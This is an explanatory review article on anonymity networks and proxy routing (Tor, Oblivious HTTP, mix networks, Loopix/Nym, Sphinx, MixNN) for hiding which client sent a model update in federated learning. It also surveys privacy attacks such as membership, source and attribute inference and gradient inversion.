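# Anonymity Networks and Proxy Routing for Hiding the Origin of Model Updates in Distributed Learning

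## What can a server learn from knowing who sent a model update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, or client (such as a phone or a hospital), trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called the model update. The server averages the updates and sends the improved model back to the clients, and the process repeats over many rounds. In decentralised versions, the clients exchange and average updates among themselves without a server.

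Keeping training records local does not make a client anonymous, because every update arrives over a network connection that carries an address, and often under an account name or device certificate. An anonymity network is a set of machines that forward other people's messages so that the recipient cannot tell where a message started. The best-known example is Tor, which people use to browse the web anonymously. The idea of sending model updates through such a network is as old as federated learning. How much it helps depends on what the updates themselves reveal and on who is watching.

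### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" and the algorithm that is still its standard form, federated averaging. Round $t$ runs like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ makes one or more passes over its $n_k$ local records, adjusting the parameters by gradient descent, and ends up with its own version $w_{t+1}^k$.
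3. The client sends $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server (or the difference from $w_t$, which amounts to the same thing), with the count $n_k$ if the server does not have it already.
4. The server takes the average, giving clients with more records more weight.

If $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates arrived, the average is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_S}\,w_{t+1}^k,\qquad n_S=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k .$$

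Take a model with a single parameter and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records, which send back the values 2, 3 and 4. The new parameter is (100·2 + 300·3 + 600·4)/1000 = 3.5. Now shuffle the three messages. For any reordering $\pi$ of the clients,

$$\frac{\sum_k n_{\pi(k)}\,w_{t+1}^{\pi(k)}}{\sum_k n_{\pi(k)}}=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,w_{t+1}^k}{\sum_k n_k},$$

because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The answer is 3.5 again. (On a real computer, rounding can change the last digits, which makes no difference to training.) Nothing in the formula refers to a name, an address or a position in the queue. McMahan and colleagues drew the practical conclusion at once: clients could strip the identifying metadata and send their updates over a mix network such as Tor, or through a trusted third party.

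The weight $n_k$ does have to be sent with its update, though, and it can help reveal the sender. If only one hospital in the group has 600 heart-failure patients, a weight of 600 nearly identifies it. A server may also want names for reasons outside the formula, such as keeping out fake clients.

### What an update gives away

Who sent an update matters largely because updates reveal something about the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues noted that, in the extreme case of a model that works on word counts, the non-zero entries in a client's total gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) sorted the known attacks by what they recover: whether a given record was in the training data (membership), some trait of the client's data (attributes), or the records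 themselves or close likenesses (reconstruction).

Membership attacks work very well in at least one current setting, the joint fine-tuning of large language models. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, tested an attack on four models of up to 14 billion parameters and reached close to 100% accuracy in most cases, using the gradients from a single round. The server only reads what it receives, but it must already have the exact text it is checking for, and it can tell only whether the client trained on that text in that round. The attack stayed effective against strong differential privacy, a defence that adds calibrated noise.

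Membership inference shows whether a record was in the training data. If the server also knows who sent each update, it can link that record to an institution or a person, as *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed. The attack starts with a record known to be in the training data and looks for the client that held it. The most likely owner is the client whose model predicts the record with the smallest error. This rule picked the right client in up to 67.1% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. It works best when local models overfit, which happens mostly when the clients' data differ from one another (non-IID data). For example, if a group of hospitals trains a COVID-19 model, the server could learn which hospital tested a patient as well as that the patient was tested. *FinP* (2025) treats membership inference and source inference as the first and second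 steps of a single attack.

If the same server receives the same updates without names, it can still work out that the record fits the seventh update best, but it can't link that update to a particular hospital. Anonymous routing can remove only that link.

An attacker can infer personal attributes from a model update without already having any of the person's records. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) inferred speakers' traits from the changed weights of three speech-recognition models, each fine-tuned on one utterance. Accuracy on two-way tests was 94–100% for age group, 80–100% for native against non-native accent and 59–81% for dysarthria, a speech disorder. For gender it was 46–64%, close to chance. The samples were small (15 speakers for dysarthria, 70 for age), and the age test only separated 18–24-year-olds from 35–44-year-olds,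 which is easier than guessing an age. Fine-tuning the shared model on more accents is a partial remedy. In a harder test with ten accents, fine-tuning it on 137 further recordings of those accents cut accuracy from at least 90% to at most 20% for every accent, but accents absent from the model's training data remained exposed.

Reconstruction is the most alarming of these threats and the most disputed. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the attacks of the preceding years and judged them "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practical systems, partly because clients normally take many training steps before sending an update, which makes individual records harder to recover. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about image models. When the server followed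 the protocol, attacks on modern classifiers and object detectors mostly failed, even if the client had trained on a single image. They recovered partly recognisable structure from only one of the standard ImageNet classifiers they tried, Swin-T. Their conclusion does not cover text, tables, or attackers with a generative model of the client's kind of data.

The latest result on tabular data, which many hospitals hold, suggests the opposite. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered all 2,048 census-income records of one client in 11 rounds, with a check that each recovered record was correct. Their server is malicious: it sends the client a tampered model. The network was small and fully connected, and in the main experiment the client sent one gradient over its full dataset per round. Clients might notice the tampering. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical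 check of the incoming parameters and argues that, with such a check in place, malicious-server attacks are no serious threat to practical systems. But it appeared ten months before *No More Guessing*, so it doesn't show whether clients would catch that attack. The two bodies of evidence can both be right, since they concern different data and different servers. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes the conditions under which reconstruction is a realistic threat as "poorly understood", which seems fair.

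Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project did not continue.

### Four things a sender may want to hide

Defences against these leaks act on the content of an update. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. The server can still see which clients took part, and the sum can still leak information. Li, Dogani and colleagues (2026) distinguish this content protection from metadata leakage, meaning what the communication itself shows about who probably sent which update, and when, in *Privacy-preserving Chunk Scheduling in a BitTorrent Implementation of Federated Learning*.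 "Hiding the sender" can mean at least four things, and a system may achieve one without the others.

The most basic identifier a server receives is the sender's IP address, which can point to a hospital's own network, or to the household and rough location of someone whose watch is used in a sleep study. The address also makes anything the update leaks more revealing. Al-Ali and colleagues give the example of a speech-disorder label, which can single out one user when combined with an IP address or location data.

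Participation in a study can itself be sensitive. *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research using fitness trackers to study sleep in patients with neurocognitive disorders and heart health in sexual minority adults. Anyone who obtains the participant list for such a study learns something sensitive about the people on it without seeing their updates. Relays alone do not protect a participant who signs in under her own name. Secure aggregation does not help either, and *AnoFel* notes that its protocols generally make it harder to hide participation because they require the server or a trusted registrar to identify every client.

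A hospital's participation is often not secret, since the consortium may have announced it. But the hospital may want to hide its link to a particular update, for instance one that shows signs of an outbreak on its wards. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with sensor data from vehicles, makes this distinction explicit. It aims to prevent attribution once participation is known, whereas earlier work on client-level differential privacy tried to hide participation. Hiding participation is the stronger requirement, because a server that can attribute an update to someone also knows that this person took part.

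A server may also be able to link one client's updates across rounds. Suppose the watch in the sleep study sends sixty updates over two months under the pseudonym "client 4417". No single update names its owner, but together they form a two-month record of one person, and if the owner is identified in any round, all sixty updates can be traced to them. Linked updates also give an attacker more information. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven membership attacks that follow measurements over many rounds, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several rounds among the extensions of reconstruction. Diana and colleagues' 11 rounds all probe the same client's data, so their server has to be able to return to that client and recognise its replies. Li and colleagues give each client a new pseudonym every round,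 so the pseudonym no longer links the updates, though other signs may still do so.

### Anonymity sets, unlinkability and entropy

The vocabulary of anonymity predates federated learning. Most of it comes from Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010), which they had been revising since 2000. In the central definition, from Hansen and Tschofenig's *Privacy Terminology* (2011), a subject is anonymous if it is "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". The anonymity set of a model update is all the clients who could have sent it, given what the attacker has seen. If eight hospitals were online in a round and the server knows nothing more, each update has an anonymity set of eight.

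Unlinkability comes in two kinds. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022) applies the term to a message and its sender, with sender anonymity meaning that nobody can link a particular message to any sender. *Frictionless Authentication System* (2018) applies it to sets of messages, meaning that nobody can tell whether two or more of them come from the same user. A client that sends all its updates as "Client 4417" has the first kind of protection as long as nobody can connect that pseudonym to its real identity, but it lacks the second because the server can see which updates share the pseudonym.

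Counting the members of an anonymity set overstates the protection when some members are likelier than others. An update with a weight of 40,000 records probably did not come from the village clinic. In 2002 researchers on anonymity networks therefore proposed to measure anonymity by entropy. If the attacker assigns probability $p_i$ to sender $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

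in bits. It is largest, at $\log_2 N$, when all $N$ senders are equally likely; dividing $H$ by that maximum gives a "degree of anonymity" between 0 and 1.

With eight equally likely hospitals, $H=\log_2 8=3$ bits and the degree is 1. Now let the attacker have reasons to favour some of them, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for four hospitals and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy becomes

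$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac18\cdot3+\tfrac1{16}\cdot4+4\cdot\tfrac1{64}\cdot6=2\ \text{bits},$$

and the degree of anonymity is 2/3. Two bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely senders, so the set still has eight members but protects, on average, like a set of four.

Even this overstates the anonymity of the hospital at the top of the list, since an attacker who names it will be right half the time. Li and colleagues use a stricter measure, which caps the probability of a correct attribution at $1/P$. By that standard the uneven example reaches only $P=2$. Entropy also need not fall when the attacker learns more. If the attacker finds out that the most likely hospital was offline, seven candidates remain, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 for each of the other four, and the entropy is still exactly 2 bits.

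### The attackers

All these probabilities depend on what the attacker can see, so a claim of anonymity means little without a specified attacker. Four kinds of attacker recur in the literature on anonymous federated learning.

- The curious server follows the protocol ("honest but curious") and studies whatever arrives: the updates, their addresses and their times of arrival. Hu, Deng and Valadi and their colleagues all assume this attacker. A server that also tampers with the model, as in Diana and colleagues' experiments, is a malicious server.
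- The outside observer, an internet provider for example, watches encrypted traffic and sees its timing, size and direction. A local observer sees some of the links, a global one sees them all. Li and colleagues leave the global observer out of their guarantees, on the ground that stopping it takes anonymous routing.
- The dishonest relay sits inside the anonymity network. It may only keep records of what it forwards, or it may delay, drop or alter messages.
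- The dishonest client takes part in the training in order to spy on the others or to spoil the model. One attacker may pose as many clients, which is called a Sybil attack; Li and colleagues assume it away by admitting only approved members.

Collusion also shrinks the anonymity set, because the attacker can rule out any client it controls as the source of an update. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi allow the attacker to control the server and all but two clients. The attacker names two honest clients, one of them trains, and the attacker must guess which one. The system counts as anonymous if the attacker does at most negligibly better than a coin toss, so the definition only requires that the anonymity set not shrink below two.

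## How do proxies, onion routing and mix networks hide a sender?

A client that connects directly to a training server reveals both its network address and its update. Anonymous routing sends the update through other machines so that no single party can both see the address and read the update. The designs differ in how many operators would have to pool their records to link the two, and in whether someone could link them just by watching the traffic.

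### A single proxy

The simplest relay is a proxy, a server that receives the client's message, replaces the client's address with its own and forwards the message. A virtual private network (VPN) does the same for all of a device's traffic. In *Tor*, the 2004 paper that introduced the Tor network, Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson write that a single proxy has the advantage of gathering many users in one place, which creates a large anonymity set. But users have to trust the operator, who sees both sender and destination. An outsider who can observe all traffic entering and leaving the proxy can also link senders to destinations.

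A hospital can use HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, to stop the operator from reading its updates. The operator still learns which hospitals take part in the training, and when. Thomson and Wood also point out in *Oblivious HTTP* that an HTTPS connection runs unbroken from client to server, so the server can tell that two requests on one connection came from the same client. To avoid that, the client has to open a new connection for every request, which is slow.

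### Oblivious HTTP

Thomson and Wood's document is an internet standard, RFC 9458, for a proxy arrangement without this drawback. It splits the work between a relay, which deals with clients, and a gateway, which does the decryption. Suppose a hospital uploads one update:

1. The hospital writes an ordinary web request that contains the update. The request names a target, the resource on the training server that will process it.
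2. The hospital encrypts the whole request with the gateway's public key, using fresh random key material, and sends the result to the relay over HTTPS.
3. The relay removes the HTTPS layer and finds a block of data it cannot open. It forwards the block, in a request of its own, to the one gateway it serves.
4. The gateway opens the block with its private key and hands the request to the target.
5. The target's answer, such as "received", returns by the same route. The gateway encrypts it with a key derived from the hospital's request, so the relay cannot read the answer either.

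| Party | Keys for the inner encryption | Sees the hospital's address | Sees the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The gateway's public key and a fresh secret for each request | Yes | Yes |
| Relay | None | Yes | No |
| Gateway | The private key | No, only the relay's | Yes |
| Target | None | No | Yes |

One operator will normally run both the gateway and the target, which doesn't reduce the client's privacy. The relay needs a different operator, because anyone who ran both the relay and the gateway could link the client's address to its update.

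The relay is in much the same position as a proxy that carries HTTPS traffic, but the gateway learns less than a server behind such a proxy would. The relay can send requests from many clients over a single connection, and because each request is encrypted separately, the gateway cannot tell which requests share a sender. Oblivious HTTP therefore provides both kinds of unlinkability against the server, which cannot link an update to its sender or to another update from the same sender. It does not hide participation from the relay, whose records would show which hospitals are in the study.

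The standard explicitly excludes traffic analysis from its guarantees. Someone who watches both sides of the relay may be able to match messages by their timing and size. Padding and a busy relay make this harder, and the relay may also delay messages if its clients know it does so, but the standard requires none of these measures.

A dishonest relay can also send the same encrypted request twice. This doesn't reveal the content to the relay, but a training server that doesn't detect the copy would count one client's update twice in the average. The gateway can detect copies by storing a value unique to each request.

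Another weakness is that if the gateway keeps using the same private key, anyone who steals it can decrypt earlier requests as well as new ones. To get copies of those requests, the thief would still need the relay's cooperation or a way to break its HTTPS connections. Operators can limit the damage by replacing the key regularly and deleting the old one.

Most important for model updates, Oblivious HTTP does not remove identifying information that the client puts in its request. A cookie, login or account number there identifies the sender even if the relay behaves correctly. The client's choice of relay and key can also identify it. For example, a gateway that gave every client a different public key could recognise each client by its key. Thomson and Wood therefore require that many clients share each configuration, but they leave it to the application to ensure this. They describe Oblivious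 HTTP as simpler than Tor and with less overhead, but with weaker guarantees.

### Onion routing and Tor

Onion routing spreads the trust over several relays. In Tor, the client's software normally picks three from a public directory and builds a path through them, called a circuit. It first agrees on a secret key with the first relay, then reaches through the first to agree on a key with the second, and through both to agree on a key with the third. To send a piece of data $m$, the client wraps it in three layers of encryption,

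$$E_{k_1}\big(E_{k_2}(E_{k_3}(m))\big),$$

and each relay removes one layer, like the skin of an onion.

The first relay's operator can see the hospital's address and that the data go on to a second relay, but not where they go after that. The second relay's operator can see only the addresses of the first and third relays. The third relay's operator can see that somebody is sending data to the training server, but not who, and cannot read the update if the hospital also uses HTTPS. The server receives the update from the third relay's address. Once the client and the relays have deleted a circuit's keys, someone who later takes over a relay cannot decrypt traffic recorded from that circuit. Oblivious HTTP lacks this protection while a key is in use.

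Tor cuts all traffic into 512-byte cells so that no piece stands out by its length. In the 2004 design, each cell has room for 498 bytes of data, so a 10-megabyte update fills about 20,000 cells. The relays pass these on as fast as they can, so when a burst of some 20,000 cells enters the network near the hospital, a similar burst leaves it near the server moments later. An attacker who can see both ends can compare the two bursts.

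Dingledine and colleagues knowingly accepted this, and they state that Tor does not aim to protect against end-to-end timing attacks. Earlier plans for onion routing had included batching, reordering and padding. They dropped all three because experience suggested that these measures used too many resources to be practical, and because even full padding of the links between relays left weaknesses. They designed Tor against an attacker who sees only part of the network's traffic and runs only some of its relays.

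They also argued that speed can improve anonymity. People hide among other users, so a slow or awkward system that attracts few users gives each of them little anonymity. I don't think this fully solves the timing problem, but it explains why a deliberately weaker design may protect people better in practice than a stronger one that few people use.

Tor has two smaller limits that matter for repeated uploads. It does not conceal that someone is using it, so a hospital's internet provider can see the connection to the first relay. The last relay can also link everything a client sends over one circuit. The client's software checks once a minute whether to change circuits, so updates sent a day apart would normally use different circuits.

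Tor had 32 relays when Dingledine and colleagues published their paper and now has several thousand. Scherer, Weis and Strufe (2023), in *Provable Security for the Onion Routing and Mix Network Packet Format Sphinx*, still make the same distinction as that paper: onion routing suits users who face a local observer, and protection against a global observer requires relays that change the order of messages.

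### Four messages through two mixes

The idea of reordering messages is older than Tor. Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, assumed that an attacker might see every message on every line and might also add, remove or alter messages. Chaum proposed a relay called a mix, which collects a batch of messages of equal size, removes one layer of encryption from each, discards duplicates and sends the results on in alphabetical order. Encrypted data look random, so their alphabetical order is unrelated to the order in which they arrived.

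Let hospitals A, B, C and D each send one update $u$ to a server through two mixes. Writing $K(R,X)$ for the data $X$ encrypted with the public key $K$ together with a random string $R$, each hospital prepares

$$K_1\big(R_1,\;K_2(R_2,\;K_S(R_0,u))\big),$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ belong to the mixes and $K_S$ to the server. (The addresses are left out, since everything goes to the same place.) The random strings prevent anyone from guessing an update, encrypting the guess with the public keys and checking whether it matches.

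The first mix receives the messages in the order A, B, C, D. It strips the outer layer from each message and sorts the contents, which happens to give C, A, D, B. The second mix strips the next layer and sorts again, giving D, C, B, A. The server removes the last layer and reads the four updates.

| Hospital | Place on entering mix 1 | Place between the mixes | Place on leaving mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
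| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Only the two mixes together can fill in this table. The first mix knows that A's message left it in second place, but not where the second mix placed it. The second mix knows that the message that arrived second left fourth, but not who sent it. The server knows the contents of the fourth update. An observer on the lines sees four equal-sized messages enter and leave each mix.

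Suppose the first mix colludes with the server. Together they know which message entering the second mix is A's, and they know the contents of all four updates. If the second mix doesn't reveal which incoming message matches which outgoing one, each update is still equally likely to be A's, which leaves the full 2 bits of entropy. A chain of mixes, which Chaum calls a cascade, therefore protects the senders even if only one of its mixes is honest. Tor lacks this property because its relays pass traffic on with the timing intact, so an honest middle relay is little help against an attacker who controls the first and last.

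The example works only if all four hospitals send a message. If only A had an update ready, the batch would contain one message and would not hide its sender. Chaum proposed that every participant contribute the same number of messages to every batch, adding dummy messages when they have too few real ones. This also hides who had a real message to send.

### How long should a mix wait?

A mix needs a rule for when to send its batch, and *From a Trickle to a Flood* (Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, 2002) compares the options. A threshold mix sends its batch once it holds a fixed number of messages. With a threshold of 100 and one arrival a second, a message waits 49.5 seconds on average, and its anonymity set has 100 members if all the senders differ. But if messages stop arriving before the threshold is reached, those already in the mix never leave. A timed mix sends everything it holds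 at regular intervals. No message waits longer than one interval, but one that arrives when traffic is low may be sent alone.

A pool mix holds some messages back each round. In one example, the mix waits until it has 160 messages, sends 100 chosen at random, and keeps the other 60 for the next round. Each message has a 100/160 chance of leaving in each round, so it stays for 1.6 rounds on average, though some stay much longer. This delay widens the set of possible senders, because an outgoing message might have arrived with the current batch or any earlier one.

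Pools also help against tampering. Chaum's argument that one honest mix is enough holds against attackers who only watch and share what they see. Serjantov and colleagues found that an attacker who can also delay and insert messages can single out one sender's message with certainty in a simple threshold or timed mix. The attack is still possible against a mix with a pool, but it takes more effort, and the attacker cannot be sure of succeeding by any given time.

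### Random delays and cover traffic

Mixes that send messages in batches make every sender follow the mix's schedule. *The Loopix Anonymity System* (Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues, 2017) removes the batches. The sender instead draws a separate random waiting time for each stop on the route and writes it into the packet. These times follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\mu$, so a message's chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long it has already waited. The next message to leave a mix is therefore equally likely to be any of those inside, and knowing when each one arrived doesn't help an observer identify it.

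If messages arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, the mix holds $\lambda/\mu$ of them on average. Twenty arrivals a second and a mean wait of half a second give ten. To see what an observer can work out, suppose four messages enter an empty mix, two leave, and three more enter. There are now five inside. Each of the three newcomers is the next to leave with probability 1/5. Each of the original four has an even chance of still being there, so its probability is 1/10. In general, if $n$ messages enter, $k$ of them remain, and $l$ more arrive, the probabilities are

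$$\Pr(\text{a given early message})=\frac{k}{n(k+l)},\qquad \Pr(\text{a given newcomer})=\frac{1}{k+l}.$$

The entropy in the example is 2.7 bits, close to the 2.8 bits for seven equally likely senders, even though two of the seven messages have already left.

All this depends on a steady supply of messages, which Loopix maintains with cover traffic. Each client sends messages at random times but at a fixed average rate. If a real message is waiting, the client sends it; otherwise it sends a dummy, which a server at the far end discards. Clients also send loops, which are dummies that travel through the network and return to the sender. An observer can't distinguish these messages from one another, and so can't tell whether a client has just sent an update or has been idle. Mixes send loops too. If too few return, someone may be blocking the mix's traffic, and the mix can respond by sending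 more dummies or, in the extreme case, by sending nothing.

Piotrowska and colleagues tested Loopix with 500 clients and six mixes arranged in three layers. With a mean delay of half a second at each stop, messages took 1.93 seconds on average to arrive. Almost all of that time was deliberate delay, since a mix processed each packet in less than a millisecond. Bandwidth was the larger overhead. Clients sent loops, other dummies and potentially real messages at equal rates, so at most a third of their traffic carried real messages. In separate simulations, the attacker kept a clear advantage when there were only one or two layers of mixes, and the researchers recommend at least three.

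Loopix was designed for email and instant messaging, mainly to hide from third parties who is talking to whom, and the Loopix paper notes that sender and recipient can identify each other. In federated learning, however, the client wants to hide from the recipient, which is the server. The paper also claims anonymity for a sender whose recipient is dishonest, but this would help a client only if nothing in its message named the client.

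Nym is a public mix network based on the Loopix design. It went live in April 2022, and its developers were still releasing new versions in 2025. A packet passes through an entry gateway, three mixes and an exit gateway, each of which removes a layer of encryption. The exit gateway then contacts the destination, which needs no special software. Every hour the network selects mixes by their past performance and assigns them at random to the three mix layers, so an attacker cannot choose which layer its machines are placed in. Operators earn tokens, and users gain access with credentials that nobody can trace to their payments. *Reliable and Private Anonymous Routing for Satellite Constellations* (2026) describes Loopix as a scalable alternative to older, slower mix networks.

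### Sphinx packets and anonymous replies

Delays and dummy packets don't help if an observer can recognise a packet by its length or its bits. Loopix and Nym use a packet format called Sphinx, which George Danezis and Ian Goldberg published in 2009. All packets have the same length and consist of a header and a payload. The header contains the encrypted route and a value from which each mix computes a key it shares with the sender. The payload contains the message, encrypted once for each mix. Each mix removes one layer of encryption from both parts and pads the header back to its old length. It learns where to send the packet next, but not how long the route is or how far along it the packet is.

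A model update fills many such packets, and Loopix does not guarantee that any of them will arrive. The client therefore needs an acknowledgement from the server, which must not learn the client's address. Chaum's untraceable return address, whose modern form is the single-use reply block, makes this possible. The client prepares a header for the return journey, with its own address in the innermost layer, and encloses it in the message. The server attaches its acknowledgement to this header and sends the packet to the first mix on the return route. Each mix opens one layer of the header to find the next stop and scrambles the payload again with a key that the client chose. Neither the server nor anyone watching the network links can recognise the resulting reply, but the client knows all the keys and can unscramble it. The mixes reject repeated headers, so each acknowledgement uses up one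 block and the client has to keep supplying new ones. Piotrowska and colleagues allowed for reply blocks in Loopix but left the analysis of their security to later work.

In Sphinx, replies in transit look just like outgoing messages, which enlarges the anonymity set of both. This design also prevents the mixes from detecting whether someone has altered the payload, because the client writes the return header before it knows the server's reply and so cannot include a checksum of it. Scherer and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls both the first and the last relay can tag a packet by damaging it and so discover which last relay a client was using, although the damage destroys the message. The attacker learns nothing more if the last relay is separate from the recipient, but if the recipient acts as the last relay, the attack links sender to recipient. It would therefore matter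 whether a training server ran the last mix itself.

Nym's *Sphinx* and the Sphinx specification of Katzenpost, another mix network project, both list protection against tagging as a feature of the format, but Scherer and colleagues' result suggests the protection is only partial. Other researchers had already shown that the original security proof used flawed definitions. Scherer and colleagues found that the proof also relied on too weak an assumption, and that the original method of handling replies through a third-party server gave attackers another way to tag messages. They then proved the security of a slightly changed version in which the client puts the reply information inside the payload.

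### The designs compared

In the table, "watching both ends" means seeing the traffic near the client as well as near the server.

| Design | Added delay | Trust needed | Attackers resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proxy or VPN | One extra hop | The operator, completely | The curious server; not someone watching both ends |
| Oblivious HTTP | One extra hop | Relay and gateway do not collude | The curious server, and a relay that tries to read updates; not someone watching both ends |
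| Tor | Three extra hops, no deliberate waiting | The first and last relays do not collude | The curious server, a local observer and some dishonest relays; not someone watching both ends |
| Batch mixes | Until each batch is full or its time is up | One honest mix, if nobody tampers with the batches | A global observer, and all the other mixes if they only watch |
| Pool mixes | Longer than for batches, with no upper limit | As for batch mixes | As for batch mixes, and tampering becomes costlier and less certain |
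| Loopix and Nym | Seconds, plus bandwidth for cover traffic | An honest mix on the route | A global observer and some dishonest mixes; loops help to detect blocked traffic |

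## How have these networks been fitted to federated learning, and at what cost?

Tor was designed for web browsing and Loopix for short messages. Researchers have sent model updates either through an existing network of this kind, unchanged, or through one built from the clients themselves. Who forwards the updates largely determines whom a client must trust and how much training slows down.

### Training through Tor

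The simplest option is to leave Tor unchanged and put the training server behind it. *Dancing in the Dark* (Fung, 2018) does this with a system named TorMentor. A curator, such as a bank that wants to predict credit-card defaults, defines the model but never communicates with the clients. A neutral third party runs a temporary server, the broker, which collects the updates. The broker is a Tor hidden service, a server reachable only through Tor, so it never receives a client's network address.

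Fung spread the clients over 25 virtual machines in separate data centres on six continents and ran the broker at a university in Canada. Tor raised the median round-trip time between client and broker from 134 to 716 milliseconds. The clients then trained a logistic regression on credit-card records, with these results:

| Clients | Training time with Tor | Without Tor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
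| 10 | 819 s | 210 s | 3.9 |
| 50 | 210 s | 34 s | 6.2 |
| 100 | 135 s | 18 s | 7.5 |
| 200 | 67 s | 13 s | 5.2 |

Fung describes the overhead as 5- to 10-fold, but the measured times give ratios of about 4 to 7.5. Training takes less time with more clients because each one sends its updates without waiting for the others.

The model had 24 input features and so only about 25 parameters, which would fit into a single Tor cell. Almost all of the slowdown must therefore come from delay rather than limited bandwidth. Fung points out that clients incur Tor's delay at every iteration and suggests that they combine many training steps before sending anything, as federated averaging already does. That would reduce the number of delays, but it would not help with the bandwidth that a larger model needs, which this experiment did not test.

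Tor hides the clients' addresses from the broker, but Fung notes that the broker can still link updates that arrive over the same connection. To deter fake clients, TorMentor makes clients solve a computational puzzle before every update. It sets harder puzzles for clients whose updates damage the model, so the broker also has to keep track of each client. The broker therefore has a series of updates from the same unnamed client, and TorMentor relies on the clients to add noise that limits what that series reveals.

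Another client may also spy, because every client receives the latest shared model, and the changes between versions reflect the updates that arrived in between. When only a victim and an attacker took part in Fung's test, the attacker's reconstruction of the victim's model disagreed with the real one on about 20% of test cases. Adding a third client raised this to about 40%. Fung had flipped the labels in the victim's data, since otherwise the victim's model was too similar to everyone else's to measure the attack. Tor's relays don't prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only the shared model. Having more participants makes the attack less accurate, and TorMentor lets each client specify how many must join before training starts.

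Later designs also use onion routing. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) mentions FedTor, for the internet of things, and FedOnion, for industrial devices on 5G networks. Both aim to hide communication paths and participants, but still depend on a central server or coordinator.

### A proxy that recombines updates

A single proxy adds less delay than Tor, but its operator can normally see who sends what. *MIXNN* (Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues, 2021) reduces the need to trust the operator by running the proxy inside an Intel SGX enclave, a hardware-protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read directly. Clients can verify which program is running in the enclave, and they encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

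The proxy also splits each update by neural network layer and sends the server new updates that combine layers from different clients. Suppose a network has two layers with one parameter each, and three clients send (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 60). The server might receive (1, 60), (2, 10) and (3, 20). No client sent any of these, but the average is still (2, 30) because each layer still has the same values, only in a different order.

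Boutet and colleagues prove this equality for any number of layers, provided the proxy waits for all clients and uses every layer exactly once. Their proof covers a plain average, not the weighted one used in federated averaging. The working system behaves more like a pool mix. It collects a fixed number of updates, then sends out one recombined update for each new arrival. The average is then exact only if the pool empties before the server computes it.

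To test how much privacy MixNN adds, Boutet and colleagues simulated a malicious server that tries to infer a personal attribute from each update, using reference models trained on other people's data. After five rounds without protection, the server identified participants' gender with about 80% and 94% accuracy in two motion-sensor datasets and 66% in a set of face photographs. With MixNN, its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Adding random noise to the updates protected participants less than MixNN did and made the main model about 10% less accurate on average.

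A server might try to put the layers back together. Boutet and colleagues argue that this would be hard because every participant's update was very similar to those of at least a few others. This evidence is only indirect because they counted similar updates and did not try to reassemble the layers.

MixNN's proxy processes updates quickly but can hold few of them in memory. For a network with five main layers, it took 0.19 seconds to decrypt and store an update and 0.03 seconds to mix it. Each update occupied 26.9 MB, and applications could use only 96 MB of the enclave, so the enclave could hold three updates at a time. Larger pools or models require encrypted storage outside the enclave and techniques that hide which parts of that storage the proxy is reading.

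Unlike secure aggregation, MixNN works without the server's cooperation, which is a practical advantage. Clients only have to direct their traffic through the proxy. Secure aggregation needs the server to participate, and Boutet and colleagues doubt that a company intent on spying would do so.

### Clients that forward for one another

Clients can also do without a separate proxy and submit one another's updates. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues proposed this in 2020. If an update always makes just one stop, however, the client that forwards it knows whose it is. Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, solve this by making the number of stops random:

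1. A client encrypts its update with the server's public key, signs the message and passes it to another client.
2. The second client submits the message to the server with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it passes the message to a third client, which makes the same random choice, and so on.
3. Each forwarder replaces the previous signature with its own, so the server sees only the pseudonym of the client that finally submits the update.

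The average number of forwarders is

$$(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i\,p^{\,i-1}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

With $p=1/2$ there are two, and the update crosses the network three times instead of once.

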